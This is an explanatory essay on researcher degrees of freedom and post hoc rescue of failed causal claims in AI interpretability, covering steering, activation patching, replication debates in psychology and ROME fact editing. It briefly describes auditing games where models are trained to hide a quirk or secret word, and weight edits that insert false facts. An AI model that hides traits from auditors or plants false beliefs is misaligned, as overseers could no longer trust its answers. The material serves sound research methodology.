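# Researcher degrees of freedom and post hoc rescue of failed causal claims in AI research

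## Causal claims about AI models and the choices that affect their tests

A causal claim about an AI model is a claim that changing one named thing changes what the model does. For example, researchers might report that a few layers of a model store a fact, that a change in training makes a model more honest, or that altering a model's internal activity stops it from giving false answers. To test the claim, they make the change and measure the outcome. If the effect does not appear, which is a null result, they have many reasonable things to try next, such as another model, an easier task, or a different way of scoring. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. A post hoc rescue occurs when one of these choices produces a success and the researcher presents it as support for the claim that failed.

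Psychologists and statisticians worked out why researcher degrees of freedom and post hoc rescue are a problem between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, mostly by studying small experiments with people. Their reasoning applies almost unchanged to AI models, except that repeating a test on a model can cost as little as a few cents.

### The five parts of a causal claim

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a long list of numbers, its activations, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it makes sense to speak of directions in that space. Imagine a researcher who has found a direction d that separates true statements from false ones, and who claims that adding direction d at layer 20 of model M lowers false answers on task T by 10 points. The claim has five parts:

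- The model is M, meaning one particular set of trained weights and not its smaller sibling or its next version.
- The task is T, with its own questions and instructions.
- The intervention is the deliberate change, here adding d at layer 20 at a stated strength.
- The measure is the share of answers that are false, under some rule for refusals and garbled replies.
- The size of the effect is 10 percentage points.

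Changing any of the five makes a different claim, which needs its own test. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers often leave the target of a claim implicit, and that they should name the exact quantity they mean to estimate and the interventions that define it.

The outcome measure is the easiest part of a causal claim to leave vague. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized Google model, to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They then removed sixteen features from layer 20, which were component directions that a separate tool had extracted from the activations. The model's answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, so a claim that these features affect the answers would pass. But 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%,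 so a claim that removing the features would make the model more truthful would fail on the same data.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation means removing or neutralising a component to see what stops working. The crudest version sets the activations to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer setting them to their average over a dataset, because zero has no special meaning inside a model. A researcher can also ablate a single direction and leave the rest of the activations alone. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) does this by replacing a state h with h − ((h · u) − m)u, where u is a direction of length one and m is a reference value. This sets h · u, the amount of u in the state, to exactly m.

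Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one layer's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. Patching is more precise than ablation because it holds constant everything the two prompts share, such as being in English and being about location.

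Patching clean activity into a corrupted run shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activity into a clean run shows what is necessary to keep it. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting either one alone changes nothing because the other still works, and a researcher who stops there will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components replaced about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. A null result can therefore be wrong about the mechanism, which is a good reason to run another experiment after a failure.

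Steering adds a direction d to a model's activations h to push its behaviour one way. The activations become h + cd, where c sets the strength. The claim about model M is a steering claim.

All three are interventions, and all three give stronger evidence than a correlation found in the activations. To find such a correlation, a researcher records a layer's activity on true and false statements and trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activity whether the statement was true. If the probe is accurate, information about truth is present at that layer, but the model may not use it. An earlier layer could produce both the pattern the probe detects and the model's answer, in which case changing the pattern would not change the answer.

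Joshi and colleagues rank kinds of evidence on a ladder borrowed from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can conclude that refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive new attempts to trick the model. The top rung concerns whether a different activation would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it complied.

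Results on the first two rungs can differ widely. The truth direction that Tiwari and colleagues studied had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it ranks a random true statement and a random false one correctly 98% of the time. Removing it flipped 18% of the model's answers. The effect is real, since removing sixteen random features flipped fewer than 1%, but its size could not have been predicted from the AUROC. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In middle layers, the activity at the objects influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layers, a probe read the count well, but patching the activity had no effect. Steering results show a similar gap. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites a benchmark on Gemma-2 in which simple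 probes were the best detectors of a concept, but plain prompting changed the model's behaviour better than any steering method.

A correlation can also appear in a model that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study that found "responses" to human emotions in a dead salmon. Its modern counterpart uses a language model with random weights. When given 300 sentences from film reviews, the model still yielded components that correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, because the analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for them.

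### The choices behind a single result

Suppose the steering test fails because false answers on T fall by only 1 point, well within the noise. The researcher added d at layer 20, but the idea behind d equally allowed layer 18. The researcher also chose the strength, the tokens at which to add d, the wording of the prompt, the randomness of the model's replies, a rule for refusals, a rule for dropping ambiguous questions, and M itself. Even two defensible options for each of these eight choices, counting the layer, give 256 versions of the experiment.

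Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much such choices can change a result. The experiment tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. Across 2,430 versions of the experiment, which varied the model family, the prompt, the question and the handling of outliers, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and reported a human-like bias "across architectures", and the comparison would have looked like a robustness check.

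Causal claims based on interventions can also depend on the researcher's choice of settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, for the circuit, or set of internal connections, that performs one task. The task is to work out that if John and Mary go shopping and John hands over the milk, Mary is the one who gets it. Mahale tried 15,840 combinations of settings, with every setting taken from published code, and 7,561 of them gave an answer. The most common answer, at 41%, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common, at 28%, placed it in late layers. Two combinations picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. Much of that disagreement came from differences in circuit size, and it fell to 27% when size was held constant and the claim was only about location. That is still a high rate of disagreement about where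 in a model something happens, though the exact rates may not hold for other models or tasks.

An analysis that a researcher chooses after seeing the data is exploratory. It can suggest a hypothesis but cannot test it on the same data. In a confirmatory test, the researcher fixes the hypothesis, the measure and the criterion for passing before seeing the data. Ideally, the researcher also records these choices in a time-stamped public record (pre-registration) and runs the test on data, tasks or models kept out of the earlier search (a holdout). Heimersheim and Nanda use "exploratory" and "confirmatory" slightly differently, for patching that searches for a circuit and patching that checks one. Checking a circuit is confirmatory in the stricter sense only if the researcher decided beforehand what result would count as failure.

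### How ordinary choices produce false positives

The term "researcher degrees of freedom" comes from Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*. They showed the danger by proving something impossible. Twenty students listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track and then gave their dates of birth. After adjustment for their fathers' ages, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, with a p-value of .040. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the song does nothing; psychologists conventionally accept anything up to .05.)

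Every number in the short report was true, but the report omitted that the study had included 34 students and a third song, that the researchers had checked for significance after about every ten participants, and that they had collected about a dozen other measures, including political orientation and opinions about Canadian quarterbacks. Without the adjustment for fathers' ages, the p-value was .33.

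They also ran simulations on pure noise, with 15,000 samples for each scenario and 20 observations per group to start. Because there was no effect to find, a single test run honestly would come out positive 5% of the time.

| Freedom that the simulated researcher used | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| A: two outcome measures (correlated at 0.5), or their average | 9.5% |
| B: ten more observations per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
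| C: adjusting for gender, or looking for an interaction with it | 11.7% |
| D: three conditions, with freedom to drop one | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

None of the four is unusual. In the steering experiment, A might mean grading the answers in two ways, and B might mean running another batch of questions when the first gives a disappointing result. Checking the results more often produces more false positives. A simulated researcher who began with ten observations per group and tested again after every new one, up to fifty, found a false effect 22% of the time.

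Researchers who run only one analysis may still have chosen it because of how the data looked. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, focus on this case and write it as φ(y), where y is the data and φ is all the decisions about how to analyse them. The researcher runs one analysis, but would have run another had the data looked different. In a planned test, by contrast, φ is settled before the researcher sees the data, and a researcher who fishes tries many values of φ and keeps the best. Gelman and Loken think that the common picture of the problem as fishing has done harm, because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the problem is not theirs.

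Gelman and Loken's best example is a study reporting that women near ovulation were more likely to wear red or pink. In response to criticism, the researchers said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this but say it does not solve the problem, because an effect for red alone or pink alone would also have fitted the theory. One scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones, and the data influenced which one the researchers tested. The same problem arises if the steering researcher finds that d works on geography questions but not on history questions. "d encodes facts about places" will seem like the obvious interpretation, but if d had worked better on history, "d encodes facts about events" would have seemed just as obvious.

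Gelman and Loken allow that these choices would matter little with large effects, large samples and little measurement error. AI researchers can easily test a model on ten thousand questions, but a larger sample of questions reduces only the noise from the choice of questions. It doesn't reduce the differences between prompts and models that drove Vaccaro's results.

In *HARKing*, the psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) had already named a related practice, hypothesising after the results are known, which he defined as presenting a hypothesis formed from the results as though one had held it all along. His survey data suggested that some forms of it were both widespread and widely disapproved of. Kerr suspected that the practice did more harm than good but left the question open, and it remains open. *HARKing: From Misdiagnosis to Misprescription* sets out conditions under which the practice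 makes findings more reliable and conditions under which it makes them less reliable.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each test of a false claim has probability a of coming out positive, then k independent tests all come out null with probability (1 − a)^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − (1 − a)^k. At a = 0.05, this chance is 23% for 5 tests, 40% for 10 and 64% for 20.

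Tests in real research are seldom independent, and positive correlation between them lowers these figures. If all the tests are really the same test, the risk stays at 5% however many there are. Row A of the table is an intermediate case, in which three tests (two measures and their average) gave 9.5% because they overlap, rather than the 14.3% expected if they were independent. Scoring the same set of answers in ten ways may therefore add fairly little risk, while testing ten different models, each producing its own answers, will usually bring the risk closer to the full 40%.

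The probability that a positive result is right also depends on how many hypotheses of that kind are true. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, a single planned test of each with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) catches 80 of the true ones and wrongly passes 45 (5%) of the 900 false ones. A positive result is then right 80 times in 125, or 64% of the time. If the researcher instead makes ten independent tries at each hypothesis and reports the best, about 361 (40%) of the false ones pass. Even assuming that all 100 true ones are caught, a reported success is right only 22% of the time. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption. If half of all hypotheses were true, the two percentages would be 94% and 71%.

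A claim that needs rescuing has already failed a test, so it is less likely to be true than it was before. If a hypothesis with a one-in-ten chance of being true fails a planned test with 80% power, that chance drops to about 2%. Success in a second planned test of the same claim raises it to only 27%. If the success is instead the best of ten further tries, the chance is under 6%.

### When a later success is a rescue

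Those calculations apply only if the later test is of the same claim, and often it is not. For example, if d fails on model M and task T, the researcher may move to M′, a smaller model from the same family, and find that false answers fall by 12 points. Or the researcher may keep M, replace T with T′, a set of short yes-or-no questions, and find the effect there. Each success is a result about a new claim with its own five parts. The new claim may well be true, and it does not conflict with the null result, because d can work in M′ and do nothing in M.

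Post hoc rescue means going on to present the success with M′ or T′ as support for the claim about M and T. The researcher might write that "steering with d reduces false answers", cite the result from M′, and attribute the failure on M to a badly chosen layer or omit it. Unlike HARKing, which changes the hypothesis to suit the data, a rescue keeps the old hypothesis and changes what counts as a test of it. Simmons and colleagues rejected a similar practice, conceptual replication, as a cure for false positives because a researcher who repeats a study in a new form can make every choice again. If the researcher instead finds that a bug kept d from ever reaching layer 20, the first run did not test the claim. A planned rerun on M and T then counts as the first test, and a pass gives the original 64%.

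## Why researchers change the model, the task or the analysis after a failure

A bug that keeps d from reaching layer 20 is easy to deal with once someone has found it, but more often the researcher has a null result and doesn't know whether there is a bug. The claim might be false, the layer might be wrong, or the grader might be counting refusals as false answers. Each of these could produce the same result, so the researcher can only tell them apart by changing the experiment or the analysis.

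A smaller model is a sensible place to start because it takes less compute to run, so the researcher can steer at every layer and at several strengths instead of guessing at one combination. It is also more likely to have published weights, which anyone outside the developer needs in order to add a direction to the activations. Simple tasks help because the researcher knows the right answers, and sometimes the steps that lead to them. If adding d at any strength cannot change the answer to "Is Paris in France?", the code or the method may well be at fault, and the failure on T is then weak evidence against the claim. A new analysis can be justified too. If the grader marked "I'm not sure" as a false answer, and steering made the model less sure, the original score mixed two effects that the researcher should separate.

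The bad reasons have to do with the researcher. Someone who has spent four months on d cannot get them back, but keeping the claim makes them feel less wasted. Null results also bring little reward. The Reproducibility Project: Psychology, a large collaboration, repeated 100 published studies. As Kunert (2016) recounts in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, 97 of the 100 original results were statistically significant. With an average power of 92%, the repeats should have confirmed about 89 of them, but they confirmed 35. A researcher who reads journals in which nearly every result is a success has good reason to think that their editors will not want a failure.

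Much of the harm from attachment to a claim comes from uneven checking. Even an honest researcher who believes the claim will go through the code line by line after a failure but seldom after a success. The researcher is therefore more likely to fix bugs that hid the effect than bugs that created it.

Researchers can run the same experiment for good or bad reasons. Suppose two researchers fail to confirm a claim on one model and then succeed on another. One reports both results and says the difference is unexplained, while the other presents the success as support for the original claim. The first may have been just as desperate for a success as the second. Readers can't find that out, but they can check whether the conclusion names the model, task and measure that the experiment used.

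### What a success supports after each kind of change

| Change after d fails on M and T | What a success supports | Further test that leads back to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | A counterpart of d lowers false answers in M′ | Work out what differs in M, adjust the intervention to suit, and run one planned test on M and T |
| Simpler task | d affects short yes-or-no answers in M | Add the features of T back one at a time, predict where the effect will stop, and finish with fresh questions from T |
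| Softer measure | d makes false answers less probable, perhaps without changing any | Predict the strength at which answers will change, and test it with the original measure |
| Subgroup | A hypothesis about one kind of question | Try fresh questions of that kind, then all of T |
| New statistic | A hypothesis that the first statistic missed something | Fix the new statistic and apply it to new answers from M on T |

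Moving to a smaller model usually changes the intervention as well. The smaller model M′ tends to have shorter activation vectors than the original model M, so the direction d from M does not fit it, and the researcher has to find a counterpart. If intervening on that counterpart works, the result is about a different direction in a different model, and the researcher still has to explain why intervening on d failed in M.

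A softer measure can detect a real effect that the original measure misses. If steering lowers the probability of the false answer to a yes-or-no question from 80% to 60%, the false answer is still the more likely one. The researcher can use the size of that shift to predict how much stronger the steering must be to bring the probability below 50%. If the answers still do not change at that strength, the claim that steering changes them has failed again.

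Small subgroups can show large effects by chance. Suppose T has ten topics with 100 questions each, about 30% of the answers are false, and steering truly lowers that share by 1 point in every topic. If the answers with and without steering vary independently, the measured difference for a single topic will typically be off by 6 or 7 points. The best of the ten topics will then show a drop of about 11 points on average, slightly more than the drop originally claimed. Testing that topic on new questions would expose the mistake. Even a real 10-point drop on one topic, with no effect on the other nine, would not restore the claim, because it would lower the share of false answers across T by only 1 point, which is what the failed test found.

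Applying a new statistic to the same answers adds no new evidence about the model, but the new statistic may still be the better one. For example, if a researcher sampled each question twenty times and treated the replies as answers to twenty separate questions, the researcher should correct the error regardless of how that changes the result.

Success on several variants of an experiment is less reassuring than one might expect. Kunert found that when independent teams repeated psychology experiments, effects that the original paper had shown more than once were no more likely to replicate than effects shown only once.

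### Popper, Lakatos and Meehl on saving a theory

Philosophers of science have long worried about this problem, because people can defend a theory against any failed prediction if they are willing to change something else. For example, the steering researcher might explain the failure by proposing that M's answer is already fixed by layer 15, so adding d at layer 20 comes too late.

Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be refutable, objected to ad hoc hypotheses, which save a theory from a failed prediction without adding a new way to test it. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he allowed an added hypothesis only if it made the theory more open to refutation. "Steering with d works, but not in models like M" breaks this rule, but the layer-15 explanation satisfies it because it implies that adding d at layer 10 will work in M, and a null result there would count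 against the explanation.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists rarely give up a theory over one failure and are often right not to. He described research programmes as having a hard core, which supporters protect, and auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. An adjustment is progressive if it predicts something new and at least some of those predictions come true. A programme degenerates when its adjustments only account for failures that have already happened.

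The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice responded to a failed prediction by keeping Newton's theory and proposing an unseen planet. He proposed the first to explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. He proposed the second, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

In the steering example, the hard core might be the claim that M represents truth as a direction and uses it, while assumptions about the layer and steering strength belong to the protective belt. The layer-15 explanation becomes progressive in Lakatos's full sense only if steering at layer 10 works. Suppose it fails, and the researcher then proposes that M settles by layer 5 and, after another failure, that M needs two directions at once. The programme is then degenerating, even though each proposal was testable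 on its own.

Lakatos's leniency applies to the theory, but the claim about M and T has still failed its test, whether or not the theory survives. Rubin (2025) argues in *Popper, Lakatos, & the Replication Crisis* that this leniency also has a drawback. Lakatos's approach can handle causal theories, but it concedes that logic alone cannot refute them, so a failed replication counts less against a theory than it does in Popper's approach.

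Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory deserves this kind of defence only if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that came true. Even then, the changes should leave the theory's core alone, follow from the core's own ideas and lead to new predictions. A correct prediction that two groups will differ is almost no support for a theory, because in psychology nearly everything is at least slightly related to everything else. In another paper of the same year, Meehl (1990) wrote that the evidence may instead be such a mess that psychologists should give up on the theory and work on something else. He had complained in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) that theories in the softer areas of psychology tend to fade away as people lose interest, without anyone having refuted or confirmed them.

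By Meehl's standard, whether d is worth defending depends on its record. If its only earlier success was that a probe could read truth from it, that record gives no grounds for defending it. If the theory behind d had correctly predicted the size of the drop on four earlier tasks, the researcher could reasonably look for a fault in the fifth test. The arithmetic in the previous section supports the same conclusion. The failed test that made a hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true very unlikely would lower a 90% chance only to about 65%.

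### Hidden moderators

After the Reproducibility Project, defenders of the original findings argued that many of the repeat studies had changed something important. Such a change could involve a hidden moderator, an unmeasured feature of the people or the setting that decides whether an effect appears. *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything*, from the National Center for Science Education, quotes the psychologist Jay Van Bavel's example of an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace. African Americans might well have reacted to it differently in Birmingham, Alabama, in the 1960s than in Atlanta in the 2000s.

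Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016) asked psychologists to rate how much the result of each of the 100 studies was likely to depend on context. Studies with higher ratings were less likely to replicate. The correlation was −.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship.

In a reply, *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, Inbar traced the whole correlation to a difference between two fields. Cognitive studies had replicated 53% of the time and studies in social and personality psychology 28%, and the raters had judged the cognitive studies much less dependent on context. Within social and personality psychology the correlation was only −.08, and within cognitive psychology −.04, neither distinguishable from zero. Van Bavel and colleagues had checked that the relationship did not differ between the fields,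 but this would also be true if it were absent from both. Inbar compares the correlation to one between having a beard and being tall, which would vanish among men and among women taken separately because it comes from men being both taller and more often bearded.

Inbar conceded that cognitive studies may replicate better because context matters less to them. But they also differ in other ways that could explain the result, such as more often testing the same person under every condition. *Eleven years of student replication projects* gives this alternative some support. It found that such designs and large original effects were the strongest predictors of successful replication, although its sample was small.

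More direct evidence mostly counts against hidden moderators as a general explanation. *Kinds of Replication* cites Many Labs 2, which repeated 28 findings with 125 samples of people in 36 countries. About half of the findings replicated, and the laboratory and sample made little difference. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes context as a frequent post hoc explanation with limited direct evidence, but it also mentions pre-registered replications in which minor changes to the materials altered the strength of an effect.

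Moderators are easy to propose after a failure. *Are we truly special and unique?* reports a failed attempt in Spain to repeat an experiment on how reminders of death affect people. Reviewers suggested that Spaniards might care less than Americans about distancing themselves from animals, fear death less, or care less about uniqueness and free will. The data made these suggestions look unlikely but could not rule them out. To test one of them, researchers would have to measure, say, fear of death in new participants and predict in advance who will show the effect.

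### Many Labs 5

The complaint that the replications had followed poor procedures was easier to test. In the Reproducibility Project, the original researchers raised concerns about 11 replication designs before data collection, and the replication teams did not fully address those concerns. Only one of the 11 replications succeeded. Gilbert, King and colleagues argued in 2016 that such unresolved flaws, along with small samples, were a likely reason for the failures.

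Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, repeated 10 of the 11 studies because they could not recruit enough laboratories for the last. They ran one version of each study with the earlier protocol and another with a protocol that was revised to address the concerns and then formally peer reviewed, in many cases by the original researchers. For a study of how quickly children spot snakes, for example, the revised version used frogs instead of caterpillars as the comparison pictures, a larger screen and a narrower age range. The teams pre-registered the protocols, and in half of the studies they randomly assigned participants to a version.

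Running the earlier protocol again helped separate two explanations for the earlier failure. If both versions had succeeded, small samples would have been the likely cause, whereas success with only the revised version would have meant the critics were right about the procedures.

| Version of the ten studies | Median participants per study | Median effect size (r) | Recovered the effect (p < .05) |
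|---|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 76 | .37 | 10 (by selection) |
| Reproducibility Project | 85.5 | .11 | 1 |
| Many Labs 5, earlier protocol | 562.5 | .04 | 0 |
| Many Labs 5, revised protocol | 629.5 | .05 | 2 |

In total, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The revised protocols raised r by an average of .002 in one planned analysis and .014 in the other, and the confidence intervals excluded an average improvement of much more than .05. The critics needed to explain a shortfall of about .3. If the original studies had been consistent with the new ones, about nine of the ten revised replications should have succeeded.

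Anyone determined to find a rescue could cite the two recoveries. One came from a study of people's willingness to reconcile after a conflict, for which the team had rewritten the story that participants read. The revised version gave r = .09 and the earlier one r = .02 (p = .012 for the difference). Across ten such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 11% of the time. In the other recovered study, the two versions did not differ reliably. The two recovered effects were also 67% and 76% smaller than the originals. In a study of racial attitudes, the revised protocol did significantly worse than the earlier one and gave an effect in the wrong direction, but nobody has taken this as evidence that expert advice is harmful.

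Ebersole and colleagues also pooled all the data, including the original data. Four of the ten effects were then statistically significant, but the median r was .07, and the effects were on average 78% smaller than in the original studies. So some of these effects may be real but much weaker than first reported.

Gilbert and colleagues do not seem to have answered Many Labs 5 in print. They maintained in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, written during the 2016 exchange, that the Reproducibility Project gave no grounds for pessimistic conclusions about psychology. The best defence since then has come from the Many Labs 5 team. Hans IJzerman, a co-author, pointed out in the Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications* (2020) that studies that had failed once may have been unlikely to improve whatever the experts advised. Ebersole and colleagues add that other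 experts might have given better advice, and that if a finding is false, repeating the study cannot show whether expert review is useful.

These are fair limits on any conclusion about expertise in general, but they are a much weaker defense of the ten original findings. Although someone can always suggest another expert or moderator, the prediction that followed from critics' 2016 explanation mostly failed for these particular studies.

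### A search for success that strengthened a null result

Trying again after a failure can also make the failure more convincing. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help to explain its behaviour.

The first step was to build a large set of causal claims about prompts. An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in a target model, edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred in 30 new replies. For instance, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b. A claim that an edit changes the behaviour counted as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, as it did here, and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15.

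A separate model, the predictor, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also call a tool up to five times. The tool was an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into labelled features. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the predictor Claude Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool.

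Karvonen and colleagues had reasons to hope for a better result. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles, and the other three had helped to create the natural-language autoencoder. So they kept trying:

- They replaced Opus with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No tool helped either model, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.
- They switched the target to Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, and also to a model that reasons before answering.
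- They varied the number of tool calls and the amount of text that each call covered. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004.
- They rewrote the instructions by hand, and then left Claude Fable 5 running overnight to optimise the instructions and settings for each tool.
- They put back the claims that their quality filters had removed.

The same kinds of freedom produced many false positives in simulations by Simmons and colleagues. Each extra attempt was another chance to get a success by luck, and none succeeded, so the null result is harder to dismiss than a single failed test. Because most of the attempts used the same claims, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent tests. If the overnight search had found instructions that seemed to work, the team would have needed to test them on new claims to confirm that they did.

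The predictor did respond to the tools. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, because the descriptions pushed it towards expecting no effect. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows how well a tool that only reads activations could score on these claims at best. The transcript may already contain most of the information anyone could use to predict the result without running the edit.

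The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a quirk, such as a secret word, and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues tried to explain the difference rather than cite those successes and dismiss the new claims as unrepresentative. A planted secret tends to show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, and the tools rarely connect it to the behaviour. The causal link appeared in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only 3 of 479 sampled true claims. This explanation came after the results, but it is specific enough to test, for example by planting quirks that are triggered by ordinary words in the prompt.

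Another possible defence is that the tools are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

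In the blog post that accompanied the paper, Karvonen and colleagues say that the tools can still be valuable. Anthropic uses them in its published safety assessments, often to study more sophisticated behaviour and what a model believed, and no one can check those answers by editing a prompt. But the claim that a model "viewed" a rule violation as legitimate often implies that the model would have behaved differently if it had not viewed it that way. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such causal claims only as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on a test with checkable answers.

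## Locating a fact or a trait in a model, and editing it there

Many causal claims about AI models include a claim about location. Someone who adds direction d at layer 20, for example, assumes that layer 20 is a good place to add it. Localisation means identifying the layers, heads or directions that carry a fact or a behaviour. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt. They traced facts to the middle layers of a language model and changed the model's answers by editing the weights there. Later researchers found that tracing a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it, and that a successful edit is weak evidence about where the fact was stored.

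### Causal tracing and ROME

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues wanted to know which part, at which layer and token, supplies the answer when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses three runs:

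- In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The model usually loses the answer.
- In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the model finish.

Call the right answer o, its probability in the clean run P(o), and its probability in the corrupted run P\*(o). The noise has a total effect of P(o) − P\*(o). The indirect effect of an activation h is the amount of probability that comes back with it:

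IE(h) = P\*(o, with h restored) − P\*(o)

Later researchers often divide the indirect effect by the total effect, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.462, the fractional effect would be 0.5.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP's contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Activations just before the answer also mattered, as expected, but the effect at the earlier site was a new finding. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs retrieve what the model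 has learned about a subject at the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt.

To test the idea, they built an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that turns a key k, which identifies the subject, into a value v, which holds what the model recalls about it, so that Wk = v. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

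1. Find the key k\* by averaging the activity inside the MLP at the last token of "Space Needle" over many short texts that end with the name.
2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output, with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be.
3. Change the weights so that k\* produces v\*:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

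Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which is v\*. The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and including it limits the disturbance to other memories.

ROME worked well in 7,500 tests that inserted false facts into GPT-2 XL. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases with the original wording and 96.4% with a paraphrase. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, slightly below the unedited model's 78.1%.

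Meng and colleagues also repeated the edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best at layer 18, close to the tracing peak at layer 15. They took this to confirm that the model stores facts in the MLPs around those layers. But they had also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at layer 18 can succeed whether or not layer 18 stored the original fact.

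### Tracing and editing the same fact

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, facts trace to the middle layers and edits there work. Someone who wants to correct a particular fact also needs to know whether the layer it traces to is the better place to edit it. For example, if one fact traces to layer 3 and another to layer 18, the averages don't show whether editing layer 3 would work better for the first.

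*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer in GPT-J did not predict how well editing it there would work. The researchers traced 652 facts that the model already completed correctly. ROME and a later method, MEMIT, edit within layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts traced to layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. The researchers then edited each fact to a false answer at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much it raised that answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

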